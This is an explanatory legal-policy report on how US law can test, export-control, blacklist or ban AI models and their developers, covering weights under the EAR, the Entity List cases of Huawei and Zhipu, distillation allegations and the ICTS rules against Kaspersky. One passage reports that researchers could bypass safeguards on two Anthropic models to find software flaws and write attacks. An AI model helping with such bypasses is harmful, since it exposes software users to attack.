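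The hardest problem is deciding what a pass should mean for a file that users can alter. If testers judge the model as published, someone can remove its safeguards the next day, and the pass won't apply to the altered version. If testers assume the safeguards will be removed, they must judge the model by its raw capability, whereas a closed model with the same capability could pass because its developer controls access. A strict standard would then also keep out powerful open-weight models from American companies, an outcome the White House has said it does not want.

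A testing rule would work mainly through repositories and cloud hosts, which could refuse to offer a model that had not passed. It could also make developers who want American customers test earlier. Users who already had the weights could keep running them. Makers of derivatives would need to know whether the original model's test result covered their version, since no agency could test every derivative on Hugging Face.

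## Stopping weights from leaving: export controls

If tests show that an American model is dangerous, the government may want to keep the model's weights out of foreign hands. The main rules for this are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter first has to work out whether the weights are an "item", whether the EAR apply to them, how the bureau classifies them, and whether anybody is exporting them. The destination, the recipient and the intended use then decide whether a licence is necessary.

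### From item to export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology, but mostly not services. Weights fit awkwardly into these categories. The EAR define software as programs, meaning sequences of instructions, but weights are the numbers that the instructions act on. They define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Commerce's first control on weights, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), listed them as technology, although the same document describes AI models as "software programs".

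The EAR apply to items in the United States and to American items anywhere else. If an American lab keeps a copy of its weights on a server in Ireland, that copy is still subject to the EAR. So are some foreign products made with American technology or equipment.

The Commerce Control List gives each sensitive item a five-character code. In 4E091, the code for model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Anything subject to the EAR but missing from the list falls into a catch-all class, EAR99. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most places without a licence, but they need one for embargoed countries, companies on the Entity List and certain uses, such as weapons work. Until January 2025 the list had no entry for model weights.

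Sending a file abroad is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export because the EAR treat it as an export to that person's home country. An American lab would need permission to email controlled weights to Toronto or to let a visiting Canadian engineer copy them in California. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

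The bureau can also notify an individual company by letter that a particular transaction now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters can be confidential, and they take effect without any change to the published rules.

### Why publishing a file frees it

Most technology and software that is already public falls outside the EAR. Under section 734.7, an unclassified item counts as published once somebody has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website or handing it out at an open conference is enough.

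When an American lab posts its weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download, the file is no longer subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Hugging Face needs no licence when somebody in Shanghai downloads it, and that person can pass it on to a company on the Entity List. If the Bureau of Industry and Security later added the model to the control list, the published file would stay outside the EAR unless the bureau also changed section 734.7.

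A developer that approves each applicant, or forbids recipients to pass the weights on, may not have published the model in the legal sense, even if thousands of people have a copy.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the free-speech reason for the exclusion as protecting free access to information. The practical reason is that a licence requirement does little to keep a file from people who can already download it.

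One restriction still applies after a model's weights are published. Americans may not help military intelligence agencies in China, Russia and several other countries without a licence, even if everything they supply is public. An American engineer could break the law by setting up a published model for such an agency, even though the agency could lawfully download the model on its own.

Publishing a model does not automatically exempt its derivatives from export controls. If someone downloads a model, trains it further and keeps the result private, the new weights are unpublished. The 2025 rule therefore had to define when such weights needed a licence.

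### The 2025 rule on weights

The Biden administration issued the rule in its final week, together with new limits on chip exports. It required a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. The bureau used training operations as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. The bureau worried that anyone who obtained the weights could remove the safeguards, and that a single theft could spread copies around the world.

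The bureau would normally approve licences for 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany, and refuse them for other countries. Companies based in the partner countries or the United States could also store weights without a licence in most other countries, but not in China, if they met security standards.

To count operations, the rule gives the example of a single simple layer with N weights. Each piece of training data takes 2N operations on the way forward through the layer and 4N on the way back, so training on D pieces takes 6ND. The same formula gives a rough figure for a language model, with each token as one piece of data. A model with 30 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes

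6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations,

which is less than 3% of the threshold. Reaching 10^26 on the same text would take about 1.1 trillion weights, all in use for every token. Later fine-tuning also counts.

The rule exempted published weights, regardless of how many operations were used to train them. The bureau knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged that "for now" the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. The rule's security guidelines for data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also protect "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

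The threshold for closed models was meant to rise with the best open model. If a closed model was trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable published model, its weights needed no licence. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download.

A private derivative of a published model was also exempt unless its maker had added too much training. In *The Parting Blow*, ArentFox Schiff interprets the control list entry as setting the limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the best published model, whichever was higher. The percentage would therefore set the limit only if the best published model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The rule's preamble gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but the control list entry is binding.

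If the best published model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and matching it would take the same number, the limit on further training is 5 × 10^25 operations.

| Weights | Training operations | Licence to export? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 1.5 × 10^26 | No, because the threshold has risen to 2 × 10^26 |
| Closed model | 3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Private derivative of the published model | 4 × 10^25 added | No, because the addition is under the limit |
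| Private derivative of the published model | 6 × 10^25 added, 2.6 × 10^26 in all | Yes |
| The same derivative, after its maker publishes it | 2.6 × 10^26 in all | No |

The rule also covered distillation. If more than 10% of the training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to count the operations spent on training it. For example, suppose a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, half of them on private text from a model with unpublished weights that took 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train. The new model would total more than 2.8 × 10^26 operations, and its weights would need a licence. If the other model's weights had been published, the total would have stayed near 3 × 10^25.

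The threshold rose with the most advanced published model, which could come from any country, so a Chinese company could free some closed American weights from control by publishing a stronger model.

The rule also covered foreign weights trained on controlled American chips. If Moonshot used such chips for Kimi K3 and passed the threshold, American law on paper covered K3's weights during the eleven days before Moonshot published them, but not afterward.

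### Whether the rule still exists

Companies were to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. But Commerce did not formally repeal it, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, to look at the announcement.

In its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026), GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect and that a blanket refusal to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

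The government can bring export cases for up to five years after a violation, so a later administration could in theory pursue a company that had relied on the announcement. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised clients to keep checking their exports against the rule. In mid-2026 the bureau still planned to formally repeal the rule by the end of September, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

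The repeal seems to have come with the chip rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that restores earlier licence requirements for advanced chips, adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and restricts data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) summarises it as reversing the 2025 rule. Gayed's investors' newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), also describes a formal repeal.

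It is less clear whether 4E091 was also rescinded. The Bureau of Industry and Security had planned to rescind "portions" of the 2025 changes, according to the agenda entry quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Its press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers chips and servers and does not mention weights. A lab that wants to send unpublished weights abroad should check the current control list. Published weights are unaffected, because section 734.7 excludes them with or without 4E091.

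### How published encryption code became free

Commerce has not always exempted published files from export controls. Until 1996 the State Department controlled most encryption software as a munition. When Commerce took over that year, its rules still controlled electronic encryption source code after the author had made it public, though a printed book containing the same code was exempt. Posting the code on a website counted as an export unless the author took precautions against foreign downloads.

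The Bureau of Industry and Security controls encryption software because of its "functional capacity," not because of any informational value. This reason still appears in a control list note that the bureau reprinted in its 2025 rule.

The government then relaxed the rules in steps. In January 2000, while the mathematician Daniel Bernstein was still fighting them in court, the Commerce Department let people post encryption source code without a licence if they emailed the government the web address. In 2011 it lifted the controls on compiled programs made from such code. In 2021 it dropped the email requirement for code that uses standard cryptography.

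Commerce could treat weights the same way. It would have to amend section 734.7, which already has a second exception, for files that let a machine make a gun. The argument about function may be stronger for weights than for source code, since programmers learn from reading source code but nobody learns much from reading billions of numbers. But critics of the encryption controls argued that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere, and foreigners can also get strong open-weight models elsewhere.

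As a milder measure than a licence, Commerce could adapt the email rule of 2000 and require a lab to give notice some weeks before it publishes a powerful model. An encryption author could send the email on the day of posting, but government testers would need earlier notice to have time to examine a model before its release.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An "is informed" letter issued under the EAR and dated June 12, 2026 led Anthropic to disable two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic was not sending its weights anywhere, but the letter required a licence for foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials had heard from an American company that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models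 to find unknown software flaws and write attacks.

The letter cited two legal grounds. One was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported hacking ability gave this ground some factual basis. But the letter covered all foreigners, including Canadians and Germans, and did not explain what military intelligence use concerned the bureau.

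The other ground was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The section mentions informing a person that a licence is required, which helps Commerce, but it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. It also rules out controls on material that the Berman amendment exempts from sanctions as information.

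The main objection is that using a model over the internet does not export it. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. Commerce told companies in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release. Its 2025 rule on weights placed no new restrictions on access through an API. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it.

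Commerce could reply that access lets a foreign laboratory distil the model. Harvard Law Review compares this with compiled software, or object code. A skilled person can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison seems right to the extent that distillation produces a different model and leaves the original weights in place.

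Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a better argument for the government, that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item. That argument could justify limits on particular answers, but the June letter restricted the models as a whole.

Control 4E091 would not have helped Commerce much, because it covers model weights and Anthropic was selling access to its models. The Harvard essay treats the control as unavailable because the administration had rescinded the 2025 rule, although GAO had found a month earlier that the rule was still in force.

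Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 in the federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*). It asked the court to set the order aside, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that the model and its outputs are informational material that the government may not restrict.

On June 26 Commerce partly backed down, exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, but that model was open to the public by July 1, so Commerce must have lifted the requirement or allowed the sales by then. If a court decides that the withdrawal leaves it nothing to rule on, Commerce's claim that access is an export will remain untested.

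### Could a letter stop a lab from publishing?

Commerce would have a stronger legal case for controlling unpublished weights than it had for controlling access to a model. Someone who receives the weights has the model itself, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving a person access to weights is probably a release of technology. A letter could therefore stop an American lab from sending unpublished weights to a foreign partner or sharing them with foreign staff.

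Stopping the lab from posting the weights publicly is harder to justify. Commerce could argue that section 734.7 removes controls only from what "has" already been made public. The weights would then still be controlled when the lab uploads them, and an upload that lets foreigners download them would be an export. The lab would answer that section 734.7 lists posting on a public website as a way of publishing, so the same act cannot also be an unlawful export.

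The lab has the stronger argument. Commerce wrote a special provision to make posting encryption code on the internet count as an export, which it would hardly have needed if posting already counted. In 2025 the bureau said it generally does not require a licence for open weights. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could place powerful models in 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items, but a new classification would not remove the exclusion for published material. To do that, Commerce would need to amend section 734.7, and the lab would probably challenge the amendment as a restraint on speech.

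Even a legally weak letter might work for a while. Anthropic had good arguments against the June order but obeyed it at once. Wilful violations of the export control act can bring up to 20 years in prison. A lab that received such a letter just before a release would probably negotiate or wait for a court, and the weights would stay private in the meantime.

The government would have to know about the release beforehand, though, because a letter that arrived even an hour after the upload would be too late. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a way for labs to work with the government on new models, but taking part is voluntary. A letter would also bind only the company that received it, and a rival abroad could publish a similar model the next week.

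The effect of export controls on each party therefore depends mostly on whether the developer has published the weights:

| Party | Unpublished weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | May need a licence to send them abroad or show them to foreign staff | Needs no licence for this model, but Commerce can still control the next one |
| Repository | May need a licence to give foreigners a private copy | Can offer the file worldwide |
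| Cloud host | May need a licence to store them abroad; Commerce's power over foreign customers' access is in dispute | Can sell access to the model, subject to the rules on chips |
| User | A foreign user may be unable to get the file, and in June 2026 lost access to a hosted model | Can download, keep and share the file |
| Maker of a derivative | Is in the same position as the developer | Can publish the result freely; under 4E091, a heavily retrained private version could need a licence |

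### China's own controls

China could also try to stop weights from leaving, and it is better placed than Washington to stop Chinese ones because Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Alibaba's repository ModelScope are all under its jurisdiction. Beijing also has a legal basis. In August 2020, when the Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China added technology for recommending content to its list of technologies that companies need permission to export. ByteDance then needed Beijing's consent to sell TikTok's algorithm to an American buyer. An Export Control Law followed in December 2020 and covers technology as well as goods.

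Beijing was considering restrictions in July 2026, but Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4.

Like Washington, Beijing would have to act before a release, but it could do so more easily because it can give a Chinese company an order with little fear of a lawsuit. It could also control the commercial agreements around the weights instead of the weights themselves. Moonshot is discussing such agreements with American cloud companies, and Chinese law already regulates contracts that license technology abroad.

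A ban on publishing weights would hurt Chinese developers, because open releases have brought them foreign users who might never have bought access from a server in China. It would also achieve part of what American opponents of Chinese models want, since American companies would get no new Chinese weights.

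## Blacklisting the developer: the Entity List from Huawei to Zhipu

The Commerce Department can also restrict exports to a particular recipient by putting it on the Entity List. In January 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Zhipu, the Beijing company that now calls itself Z.ai and publishes the GLM models. Americans kept downloading GLM models, which the listing did not prohibit.

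### How a listing works

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. It adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, as BIS (2025) explained in the rule that listed Zhipu. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list for years.

To list a company, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not have to prove that the company broke a law, and Commerce does not have to ask for public comment first. In November 2026 Commerce listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others because they might divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*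 (2026), the rule does not state that any of them had done so. One of the seven is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies that it ever diverted restricted chips.

Nobody may export, re-export or transfer a covered item to a listed company without a licence, whether the company is the buyer, a middleman or the final user. Most entries cover everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary office software, and Commerce usually presumes it will refuse the licence. A listing doesn't restrict the company's own sales, so Huawei's listing did not by itself make it illegal for an American to buy a Huawei phone.

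In September 2025 BIS extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. Two months later, during a trade truce with China, it suspended the extension until November 9, 2026. Anyone who supplies a listed company's subsidiary now has to check whether the extension is back in force.

### What the listing did to Huawei

The Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List on May 16, 2019. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites a 13-count federal indictment alleging that Huawei had evaded American sanctions on Iran. The department also listed foreign affiliates because it expected Huawei to use them to get around the restrictions. It later added 46 more affiliates.

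Commerce kept renewing the temporary licence for existing networks and phones until August 2020. By then the department had found a bigger gap. Huawei designed its own phone chips and had them made in Taiwan by TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. TSMC used American equipment, but the finished chips were foreign-made, so the EAR mostly didn't cover them.

In May 2020 BIS extended the rules to certain foreign-made items. Factories abroad now needed a licence to supply Huawei with chips it had designed if they used listed American technology or equipment to make them. BIS (2020) applied the new control to companies with a special footnote in the Entity List, which at first meant Huawei and its affiliates. In August BIS also covered chips designed by other companies, to stop Huawei from buying standard ones instead. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September. Seagate, which kept selling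 Huawei hard drives made abroad, agreed in 2023 to pay a $300 million penalty.

Huawei's revenue still grew by about 4% in 2020, to 891 billion yuan, partly because it had stockpiled chips. In 2021 revenue fell by 29%, to 637 billion yuan, and revenue from phones and other consumer products fell by half. Part of that drop came from the sale of its Honor phone brand, which Huawei sold because it could no longer get enough parts. By 2024 total revenue was back to 862 billion yuan, and Huawei was selling phones with advanced chips made in China. The restrictions did serious damage for several years, mainly after the Commerce Department extended them to foreign factories.

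Huawei's phones also lost Google's app store and other proprietary Google software, but they could keep using the Android code that Google publishes, because published code is outside the EAR. The same exclusion lets Zhipu download American open-weight models and the free tools that most developers use to train their own models.

### Standards bodies

The listing also caused trouble in standards bodies, where engineers from competing companies agree on how phones and networks should work together. Explaining unpublished technology to a Huawei employee counts as exporting it to Huawei. Huawei was among the most active companies in writing the 5G standard, so American companies feared that an ordinary technical discussion could be a violation. If their engineers stayed silent, Huawei would have more say over the standard.

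Some organisations went further than the law required. In May 2019 the IEEE, an American engineering association, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after Commerce clarified the rules.

Commerce needed several attempts to solve the problem. The first temporary licence allowed work on 5G standards, but Commerce dropped that permission in August 2019 and issued guidance instead. In June 2020 it wrote an exception that let companies share less sensitive technology with Huawei to develop a standard. In September 2022 it extended the exception to all listed parties and to software.

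Zhipu benefits from that change, but only for work on standards that participants intend to publish. An agreed file format for model weights might qualify, but private help to make a GLM model run faster would not.

### Zhipu and its American users

BIS listed ten Zhipu companies in January 2025, saying their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the listing would not greatly affect its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*. A year later it went public on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

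Zhipu also kept publishing models. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified a Zhipu model as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about twenty months after the listing. On November 23, 2026, it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights.

Zhipu might still have done better without the listing. But Chinese companies already needed licences for the most advanced American chips, so the listing took away less from Zhipu than the 2020 rules took from Huawei. Zhipu's recent difficulties have other causes. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu had planned to release a larger model, GLM-5.5, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and expected the November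 chip rule to push the release into 2027.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 intrusion and ran the model on its own infrastructure, according to Just Security. Hugging Face sent nothing to Zhipu, so the listing did not apply. The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI also downloaded GLM-5.2, although another office in the department had put Zhipu on the Entity List.

| What an American firm does | Does the listing require a licence? |
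|---|---|
| Downloads the weights, runs them or changes them | No |
| Hosts the model for customers who are not listed | No |
| Pays the developer for access or a commercial licence | No, because money is not an "item" under the EAR |
| Sends prompts to the developer's own service | Yes, if they contain unpublished technology or source code |
| Reports a bug | Not if the report is public; a private report with technical detail may need one |
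| Contributes code | Not if the code is public; private code needs one |
| Sends the developer a private, improved version of the model | Yes |

The row on prompts matters most for programmers. If an engineer pastes a company's private source code into Zhipu's online service, the company has probably exported that code to a listed party. This applies even to code that could go to almost any other Chinese company without a licence. Running the downloaded model on the company's machines avoids the problem, so the listing gives American firms another reason to prefer the weights to Zhipu's service.

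Commerce's treatment of Huawei is the best guide to whether reporting a bug to Zhipu requires a licence. The temporary licence of 2019 allowed people to tell Huawei about security flaws in its products, and the department made a version of that permission permanent in 2020. This suggests that private reports can require a licence, and the permission does not extend to Zhipu. Security researchers normally warn the developer privately before publishing a flaw. A researcher who finds a flaw in GLM software can avoid the licensing question by publishing it immediately, but then attackers learn of it as soon as Zhipu does.

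The rules are simpler for public code. If an American engineer submits a correction to a project that anyone can read, the correction is published and Zhipu may use it. The same applies to derivatives, so Nvidia could put its compressed version of GLM-5.2 on a public website without a licence, even though Zhipu could then download it.

### Listing a developer for distillation

Some American officials and lawyers want to put DeepSeek and Moonshot on the Entity List because of how they allegedly trained their models. In April 2026 the White House science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In September three federal agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). They assessed that six leading Chinese developers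 had run such campaigns and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*).

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for putting Chinese developers that copy American models on the Entity List. American companies can close suspicious accounts, but a developer loses little when they do and gains a lot when its accounts go undetected. The article argues that only the government can impose a penalty large enough to change that. It also warns that abilities copied from American models could reach China's military. It recommends starting with the Entity List, holding sanctions in reserve, and preserving the government's discretion so that it can offer to hold back if the copying stops.

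A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April would create a procedure for using the Entity List against distillation of American models. The executive branch would have 180 days to identify who had done this on a large scale. Commerce and the Entity List committee would then decide by majority vote whether to list them and certain majority-owned affiliates. Commerce could act without the bill, because the existing test does not require an illegal export. The committee would only need to find, based on specific facts, that the distillation harmed national security or foreign policy interests.

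The evidence is the weak point in the case for a listing. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* itself accepts that the public record does not show how much any one laboratory depends on distillation. The timing also weakens the allegation against Moonshot, because Kimi K3 followed Fable so soon. The government may have classified evidence, but a listing based on it would do little to persuade other countries. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation baseless and a double standard, said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened to respond to any measures that harmed China's interests.

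Just Security's other article, which favours testing models, objects that officials would be using national security powers to protect one company's intellectual property. Officials listed Zhipu because of a military connection, but listing Moonshot for distillation alone would rest on something closer to a commercial dispute, unless they could show where the copied abilities ended up.

The same article calls it "puzzling" to use export controls against imports. That is a good objection to a listing meant to keep Kimi out of the United States, but not to one meant to hamper Moonshot, because a listing could do that even if every American kept using K3.

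### What Moonshot and DeepSeek would lose

Being put on the Entity List would make it much harder for either company to get a licence for American chips. The Trump administration has agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China in return for a quarter of the revenue, and a company on the list would probably lose the chance to buy it. The company would also need licences for ordinary servers, networking equipment and commercial software.

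Companies could once get around such limits by renting chips abroad, but the November chip rule already restricts large rentals by Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it applies to Moonshot whether or not Moonshot is on the Entity List. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

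Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls may backfire. Chinese cities help AI companies pay for computing, and some give more for Chinese chips. One Beijing district repays 40% of the cost for Chinese chips and 30% for others. When American chips become scarce, developers depend more on this support and have more reason to do what Beijing wants, including finding ways to copy American models. Sun accepts that this effect depends on Chinese chips being good enough to train competitive models. The delays The Business Times describes suggest they may not be, although its report relies on unnamed sources and the companies' expectations.

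Partnerships are harder to predict. Microsoft could lawfully keep selling access to K3 and pay Moonshot a share of the revenue. Its engineers could not give Moonshot unpublished code or technical advice without a licence, so the two companies would find it hard to prepare a new model together before release. Microsoft might also decide the business was not worth the trouble. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* expects a listing to bring substantial screening work for cloud companies, intermediaries that pass on requests, and model platforms. A listing could therefore drive American partners away from lawful dealings, as when the IEEE briefly shut out Huawei's reviewers.

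Airbnb and DoorDash told Congress that they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). They would therefore have no partnership to end if Commerce put a Chinese developer on the Entity List. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and it could keep them if Commerce listed Alibaba.

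By early December 2026 Commerce had not listed DeepSeek or Moonshot, nor had it listed any Chinese developer for distillation. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the committee approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025. Such a vote does not affect suppliers until BIS publishes a rule. The Megaspeed listings show that the administration was still willing to act against suspected chip diversion.

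A listing thus mainly affects the developer, which loses American supplies and private technical help but can still publish its models. Repositories can offer those models and need to take care only with unpublished material they send to the developer. Cloud hosts can sell other customers access to the models and pay the developer, though they may prefer to drop them. Users can download and run the models, but take a legal risk if they send private code to the developer's service. Anyone who makes a derivative can publish it for everyone, including the listed developer, but needs a licence to send the developer a private copy.

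## Prohibiting a foreign supplier's technology: the ICTS rules and Kaspersky

The Entity List restricts only what Americans send to the entities on it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, is therefore wrong to describe a listing as effectively blocking American access to a Chinese laboratory's technology. To keep technology out, the Commerce Department would use its rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS), which let it forbid Americans to buy, install or even use a product from a foreign adversary. In 2024 it used these rules against one company, Kaspersky, and in January 2025 it used them against a category of products, the Chinese and Russian technology that connects cars to outside networks.

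### What counts as a transaction

On May 15, 2019, the day before Commerce added Huawei to the Entity List, President Trump declared a national emergency over technology from foreign adversaries and signed Executive Order 13873. The order relies on IEEPA, the statute behind most sanctions. It prohibits any "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of information and communications technology if the technology has certain foreign links and the Secretary of Commerce finds it too risky. The order calls each of these acts a transaction.

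The ICTS rules define the technology they cover as any hardware, software or other product or service whose main purpose is to process, store, retrieve or communicate data electronically, or to enable those functions. Model weights fit this definition more easily than they fit the export rules, where lawyers have to ask whether weights are software or technology. A weight file doesn't process data by itself, but it enables other software to do so.

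The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the order into rules, 15 CFR part 791, whose final version took effect in February 2025. BIS defines "importation" to include electronic transmission, so Moonshot imports a model into the United States when it uploads the file from Beijing to an American repository. "Dealing in" covers receiving and licensing as well as buying and selling. Some companies asked BIS to limit the term to financial transactions, but it refused because suppliers give away some products of concern, such as antivirus programs.

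Other companies wanted BIS to drop the word "use", or at least to exempt research and testing. BIS kept the word and left it undefined. It also declined to exempt information in the public domain, so the ICTS rules have no equivalent of the exclusion for published material that takes open weights out of export control.

The rules also cover continuing activities, such as software updates and hosting applications for consumers to download. App stores host applications this way, and Hugging Face does much the same with models. Parties to a transaction can include developers, licensors, brokers, intermediaries and end users.

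### The foreign link and the risk

Commerce can prohibit a transaction only if a person tied to a foreign adversary designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the technology. A company is tied to an adversary if its headquarters or main place of business is in the adversary's territory, or it is organised under the adversary's laws. A company elsewhere also counts if people or companies with such ties control it, for instance through a large minority shareholding or a contract. Moonshot meets this test because it is in Beijing. Commerce would not have to show that the Chinese government had any part in making Kimi.

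An American company's product can qualify too. BIS gives the example of software that an American develops with a company under a foreign adversary's control.

IEEPA also requires that the transaction involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. BIS interprets this as any interest, direct or indirect. The technology must belong to one of five groups, one of which, critical and emerging technologies, includes artificial intelligence. Earlier versions of the rules exempted some products with fewer than a million users or sales. BIS removed these thresholds because a product with few users could still do serious harm if, for example, those users had access to sensitive government information.

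The Secretary must then find an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of information technology in the United States, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or another unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety. Neither the order nor the rules define "undue" or "unacceptable", but the rules list factors for the Secretary to consider, including the adversary's control over the product's design, the severity and likelihood of the harm, and whether safeguards could reduce it.

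### From review to penalty

Commerce can open a review on its own initiative, after a referral from another agency, or after receiving information from a private company, which may be a competitor of the supplier. If the Secretary concludes that the transaction meets the tests, other agencies have 21 days to comment.

The Secretary then writes an initial determination, which sets out the facts and proposes either a ban or conditions. Commerce notifies the agencies at least 21 days before serving it. The supplier has 30 days to dispute the facts or offer safeguards, and Commerce can extend that deadline by up to 30 days. The supplier has no right to see classified evidence.

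Before making the determination final, Commerce asks the other agencies to agree and treats 14 days of silence as agreement. It is supposed to finish within 180 days of serving the initial determination, though the Secretary can extend the deadline by stating the reason in writing.

The periods for comment and reply total 86 days (21 + 21 + 30 + 14) if everybody uses them in full and nobody gets an extension. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after those of K3, so a case against a single model would be nearly out of date by the time it ended, even if Commerce needed no time to investigate. BIS notes that its reviews have so far covered everything a single supplier provides, which avoids this problem. The Secretary can also skip steps when following them would probably cause unusual and extraordinary harm to national security.

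Commerce also has wide discretion over the remedy. Law360's *Inside New Commerce Tech Restrictions* (2025) reports that BIS dropped an earlier commitment to use the least restrictive means. The Secretary can now order any measures he or she considers necessary.

Anyone who takes part in a prohibited transaction, or knowingly helps with one, risks a civil penalty of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A host that paid Moonshot $10 million under a prohibited agreement could owe $20 million. The fixed amount would apply to a free download, because the transaction's value is zero. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

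### The case against Kaspersky

In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to stop using Kaspersky's products. According to Mayer Brown, news outlets reported around that time that Russian hackers had used the company's software to steal classified material from a National Security Agency contractor's computer. Private users, including companies that run critical infrastructure, could still buy the software.

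The Justice Department referred Kaspersky to Commerce on August 25, 2021. Commerce subpoenaed the company in May 2022, met with its representatives twice that year and served the initial determination in October 2023. Kaspersky answered in January 2024, and the Secretary signed the final determination on June 14, nearly three years after the referral. It was the first final determination under the ICTS rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*.

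The Bureau of Industry and Security gave three reasons, one of which was Russian jurisdiction. A Russian company held the rights to the software, and Eugene Kaspersky, the founder, majority owner and chief executive, lived in Russia. Russian law requires companies to assist the security service, the FSB, and the company did not dispute that this requirement applied to it.

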